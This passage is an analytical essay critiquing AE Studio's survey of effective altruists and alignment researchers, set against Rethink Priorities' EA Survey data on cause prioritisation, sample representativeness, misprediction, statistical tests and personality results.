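Moss thought AE Studio's claim was overstated. In Rethink Priorities' 2020 data, global poverty was only slightly ahead of AI risk, and animal welfare was well behind both. He also thought the near-tie hid a split between highly engaged EAs, who put longtermist causes first, and less engaged EAs, who leaned towards causes that help people now. In their report on an earlier EA Survey, Moss and Schmiess had found that support for longtermist causes rose with self-reported engagement.

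Berg replied that the samples differed. AE Studio had looked for people who spent more than five hours a week on a specific cause, while the EA Survey included hundreds who were still deciding what to do or who worked in ordinary jobs and donated. He described his sample as "almost entirely composed of highly engaged EAs", so low engagement could not explain the group's lack of enthusiasm for longtermism.

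This reply doesn't answer Moss's objection, because the EA Survey can also be narrowed to highly engaged people. Moss did this for more than 500 employees of EA organisations and 800 people doing direct work, and both groups gave the highest priority to AI risk and biosecurity. If active involvement led people to give AI risk lower priority, these groups' answers should have been closer to those of AE Studio's respondents than the full EA Survey's were, but they were further away.

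Berg's other defence was that the surveys asked different questions. AE Studio asked how promising each cause was, while the EA Survey asked how far EAs should prioritize it, which makes people think about trade-offs. Moss accepted that this might explain part of the difference in results, but thought the EA Survey's question was a better guide to priorities. A respondent can call every cause promising. "Promising" can also suggest that a cause is young and undeveloped, so a person might call a small cause promising and still want most of the money to go to a bigger one. Moss admitted that this second sense was unlikely to explain global health's high ratings, since it is among the oldest and largest EA causes.

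Berg then argued that Rethink Priorities had itself recently replicated his results. In its research on why people were dissatisfied with EA, some had complained that the movement paid too much attention to AI and too little to animals and global health. Moss answered that the second complaint came from a group of 38 people, of whom eight had mentioned animals and four global poverty. Those numbers are very weak evidence of which causes EAs in general prefer. But Moss did think both organisations' results showed that at least a significant minority believed EA had moved too far towards AI and longtermism, and Berg agreed.

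They still disagreed about how to describe the community. AE Studio's original heading was "EAs have lukewarm views about longtermism". Moss preferred to say that EAs were divided, with one group supporting longtermist causes and another supporting causes with nearer-term benefits. Berg said he would have used "divided" if the answers had formed two peaks, but they formed one, slightly on the negative side.

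He later changed the EA Forum heading to "EAs are not collectively aligned about longtermism" and limited the claim below it to "the EAs we sampled". The second change matters more, because Moss had said the word "lukewarm" was not his real objection. The LessWrong version still has the old heading, and the body of the EA Forum version still refers to EAs' "generally lukewarm feelings towards longtermist causes".

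### What the EA Surveys found

Shortly after the exchange began, Rethink Priorities published newer data in *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization* (Elsey and Moss, 2024), based on about 3,000 people who had answered in late 2022. Global poverty and AI risk had the highest ratings, closely followed by biosecurity. Highly engaged respondents rated AI risk highest.

Elsey and Moss also counted how many people gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes, or only to "neartermist" ones such as global poverty and mental health. The 2024 EA Survey instead asked people to divide EA's resources between broad groups of causes. It had roughly 1,850 respondents, according to Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* Both surveys split respondents by how engaged they said they were.

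| | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|
| 2022: only longtermist causes rated highest | 47% | 26% |
| 2022: only neartermist causes rated highest | 13% | 31% |
| 2024: average share of resources for longtermist causes | 38.9% | 29.7% |
| 2024: average share for near-term causes helping humans | 29.6% | 45.8% |

These figures strongly support Moss on engagement. The 47% to 13% comparison slightly overstates longtermism's lead, because the longtermist group contained five causes and the neartermist group three, which gave longtermist causes more chances to come top. Neither group included animal welfare, one of the causes AE Studio's respondents liked best. The 2024 figures avoid the problem of unequal groups and show a smaller lead for longtermist causes among the highly engaged, who would give more than 60% of resources to something else.

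AE Studio gets its best support from a supplementary survey of about 600 people that Rethink Priorities ran in December 2023 and January 2024, just before AE Studio's own. On average, respondents gave global health and development 29.7% of resources, AI risk 23.2%, farmed animal welfare 18.7%, other existential risks 16.0% and wild animal welfare 5.1%. The order was the same among highly engaged respondents, though they gave more to AI risk and farmed animals and less to global health. So EAs also put global health ahead of AI risk when they had to divide up resources, the kind of question Moss preferred. But AI and the other existential risks together received 39.2%, well above global health and the 23.8% for farmed and wild animals combined.

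To measure support for longtermism as an idea, Elsey and Moss asked whether effects on the very long-term future are "the most important consideration when it comes to doing good". In 2022, 46% agreed and 37% disagreed, and the answers formed two peaks, consistent with Moss's word "divided". The 2024 answers also had two peaks, with very slightly less agreement on average.

The single peak in AE Studio's results doesn't contradict this, because the survey's statements were about what the movement should do. Moss suggested that a committed longtermist might not want EA to have any primary focus, or might think the shift had been handled badly. The 2024 allocations fit the first explanation, since people who would give longtermist causes the largest share, but well under half, could reasonably reject a "primary focus".

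Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* warns readers not to infer too strong a relationship between involvement and priorities, because its measure of priorities was imperfect and the survey might have missed other influences. The EA Survey also relies on volunteers, so its respondents may not be typical either.

### Who answered AE Studio's survey

AE Studio's EA sample was older and less male than its alignment sample. Most of the EAs were over 30, about 60% were men, and about 65% had been involved in EA for at least two years. Around 80% called themselves progressive to some extent, compared with 55% of the alignment researchers. Only two EAs and four alignment researchers identified as conservative.

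Berg's claim that nearly all of these EAs were highly engaged is hard to confirm. While recruiting, Berg promised to keep answers from people who spent less than five hours a week on an EA cause. But in a comment on Rethink Priorities' personality data, he wrote that "we only included participants who spend ≥5 hours/week" on one. Both statements can be true of the full sample only if nobody below the threshold took part, and at least one person who had said they were below it told Berg that they would fill in the form.

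The donations give a rough check, since 164 of about 250 respondents directed one. For 90% of the sample to have met the threshold, 61 of the other 86 would have to be eligible people who answered after the donations stopped. That is possible but would be a little surprising, since AE Studio stopped the donations partly because it already had a reasonable sample.

The threshold isn't a very good measure of engagement with EA either. Someone who volunteers six hours a week at an animal shelter's policy office might meet it without taking much interest in the movement's debates. When a LessWrong reader predicted that the most involved EAs would be keener on AI safety, Berg replied that it was hard to find a variable in the data that cleanly separated more involved EAs from less involved ones. He tried years in EA and found no cut-off at which opinions on AI risk differed significantly. That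 is some evidence against the reader's prediction, but someone can spend years in EA without being very involved.

The respondents' field of work may matter more than how many hours they put in. AE Studio aimed its survey at EAs outside technical alignment, which left out many of the people most likely to rate AI risk highly. The EA Survey had no such restriction. This difference alone would push AE Studio's average rating for AI risk below the community's, though nobody has calculated by how much.

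Animal advocates also seem to have been unusually common among AE Studio's respondents. Of the 164 donations, 81 went to animal charities and funds, 56 to global health and mental health, and 22 to the Long-Term Future Fund or biosecurity. The other five went to Charity Entrepreneurship, which starts new charities. Wild Animal Initiative alone received 31, or 19% of the total, whereas respondents to Rethink Priorities' supplementary survey allocated 5.1% of resources to all wild animal welfare. This comparison is loose, because people might sensibly send $40 to a small charity without wanting it to receive a fifth of EA's money. But Moss had independently noticed that AE Studio's ratings of animal welfare were heavily bunched at the top, while those in his own survey were spread fairly evenly around the middle. A large group of animal advocates would explain both the donations and the ratings.

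### Did effective altruists misjudge their community?

AE Studio found the misprediction results the most surprising, and recommended that communities regularly check their beliefs about themselves. But it compared respondents' predictions about the whole community with those respondents' own views. If the sample was unrepresentative, respondents could have described the community accurately and still appeared wrong.

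Let *S* be the sample's average own rating, *P* its average prediction and *C* the true average for the community. Then

*P* − *S* = (*P* − *C*) + (*C* − *S*).

The first term on the right is real misprediction, and the second is the difference between the community and the sample. For AI risk, the total gap is 4.43 − 3.84 = 0.59 points. AE Studio in effect assumed that *C* equals *S*, which would make the whole gap misprediction. If the community's true average were 4.2, only 0.23 points would be misprediction and the other 0.36 would come from the sample. We don't know *C*, because nobody has put AE Studio's question to a representative group of EAs.

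Berg unintentionally provided some support for this rival explanation. He told Moss that respondents' predictions were closer to Rethink Priorities' 2020 results than their own opinions were. He offered this as a check on the finding, since it showed that respondents had expected what Moss expected. But the same pattern would appear if the respondents were an unusual group of EAs who knew what other EAs thought.

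The sample probably doesn't explain all of the misprediction. Respondents predicted that AI risk would rank above global health, but Rethink Priorities found global poverty marginally ahead in 2020 and global health clearly ahead in the supplementary survey. Respondents also seem to have expected more enthusiasm for longtermism than the EA Survey's near-even split supports. I read the numbers as showing a real misprediction, but a smaller one than AE Studio reported.

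The choice of statistical test is a lesser problem. AE Studio used a Mann–Whitney test and reported *U* = 14,264 for the gap on AI risk. Two sets of 250 answers make 62,500 pairs, so a randomly chosen person's own rating was higher than a randomly chosen prediction about 23% of the time, counting ties as half. The test is meant for two independent groups, but here the same people gave both answers. A paired test, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, would subtract each person's own rating from their prediction and check whether the differences tend to be positive. The gap is so large that it would almost certainly remain significant, though a paired test couldn't correct for an unusual sample either. The paired differences would also show how many individuals thought the community was keener on AI risk than they were, which the pooled averages can't show.

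AE Studio's comparison with the false consensus effect is also doubtful. If everyone assumed that the community agreed with them, their own ratings would be identical to the ones they predicted, and AE Studio's method would find no misprediction. Detecting false consensus would require checking whether people who favor AI risk as a cause predict more support for it than people who don't. Anyone could check this with the answers in the *alignment survey dashboard*.

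The EA results look more like pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately hold one view but wrongly believe that most of the others hold a different one. The term would also fit the alignment researchers who did not expect AGI within five years but thought their colleagues did. In both cases, it applies only if the respondents were typical of their communities.

### Personality and moral values

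According to AE Studio, alignment researchers and EAs both scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, with the largest difference on neuroticism. EAs, but not alignment researchers, were also more agreeable than the general population. EAs scored higher than alignment researchers on agreeableness, by about a third of a standard deviation, and on conscientiousness, by slightly less.

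Rethink Priorities collected personality data from about 1,500 EAs in 2018 and published it after seeing AE Studio's results. It found lower agreeableness, extraversion and neuroticism than AE Studio did. Male EAs were less neurotic than other men their age, while AE Studio's comparison would suggest the opposite.

Differences between the questionnaires may explain much of the gap between the two surveys' results. Rethink Priorities used a very short test with two items per trait, one of which asked whether people were "critical, quarrelsome". Many EAs said they were, which lowered their agreeableness scores. Berg pointed out that AE Studio's test had no reversed items of this kind for agreeableness. He also mentioned the six years between the surveys and the difference in sample size. Moss doubted that EAs' personalities had changed much in that time, since the community's age and gender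 mix had barely changed.

Rethink Priorities compared EAs with people of the same age and sex, which matters because women and younger people tend to score higher on neuroticism. AE Studio compared its respondents with the average from the paper that validated its test, whose participants all appear to have been Brazilian. Rethink Priorities' 2018 comparison is therefore more convincing evidence on whether EAs are unusually neurotic.

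On moral values, AE Studio found that both groups scored low on traditionalism and high on compassion, but that EAs valued compassion more and alignment researchers valued liberty more. The compassion result is solid for these samples, but the statistics for liberty are inconsistent. AE Studio reported *U* = 16,035 with a *p*-value near zero. With 250 EAs and 125 alignment researchers, there are 31,250 pairs, so two identical distributions would give a *U* of 15,625. The reported value is so close to this that the difference would be far from significant. Either the figure is a misprint or the test used different numbers of people.

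Both groups were patient, and fewer than 15% of either had a strong appetite for risk. AE Studio wrote that impatience correlated "moderately" with support for theoretical alignment work, but the link was weak and could be due to chance. The survey produced at least 13 psychological scores, and comparing each with the four research categories would give at least 52 correlations. Even if none of the relationships were real, we would expect one or two to reach *p* = 0.03. Rethink Priorities, which had a much larger sample and corrected for the number of tests, found only small associations between EAs' personalities and the causes they prioritized.
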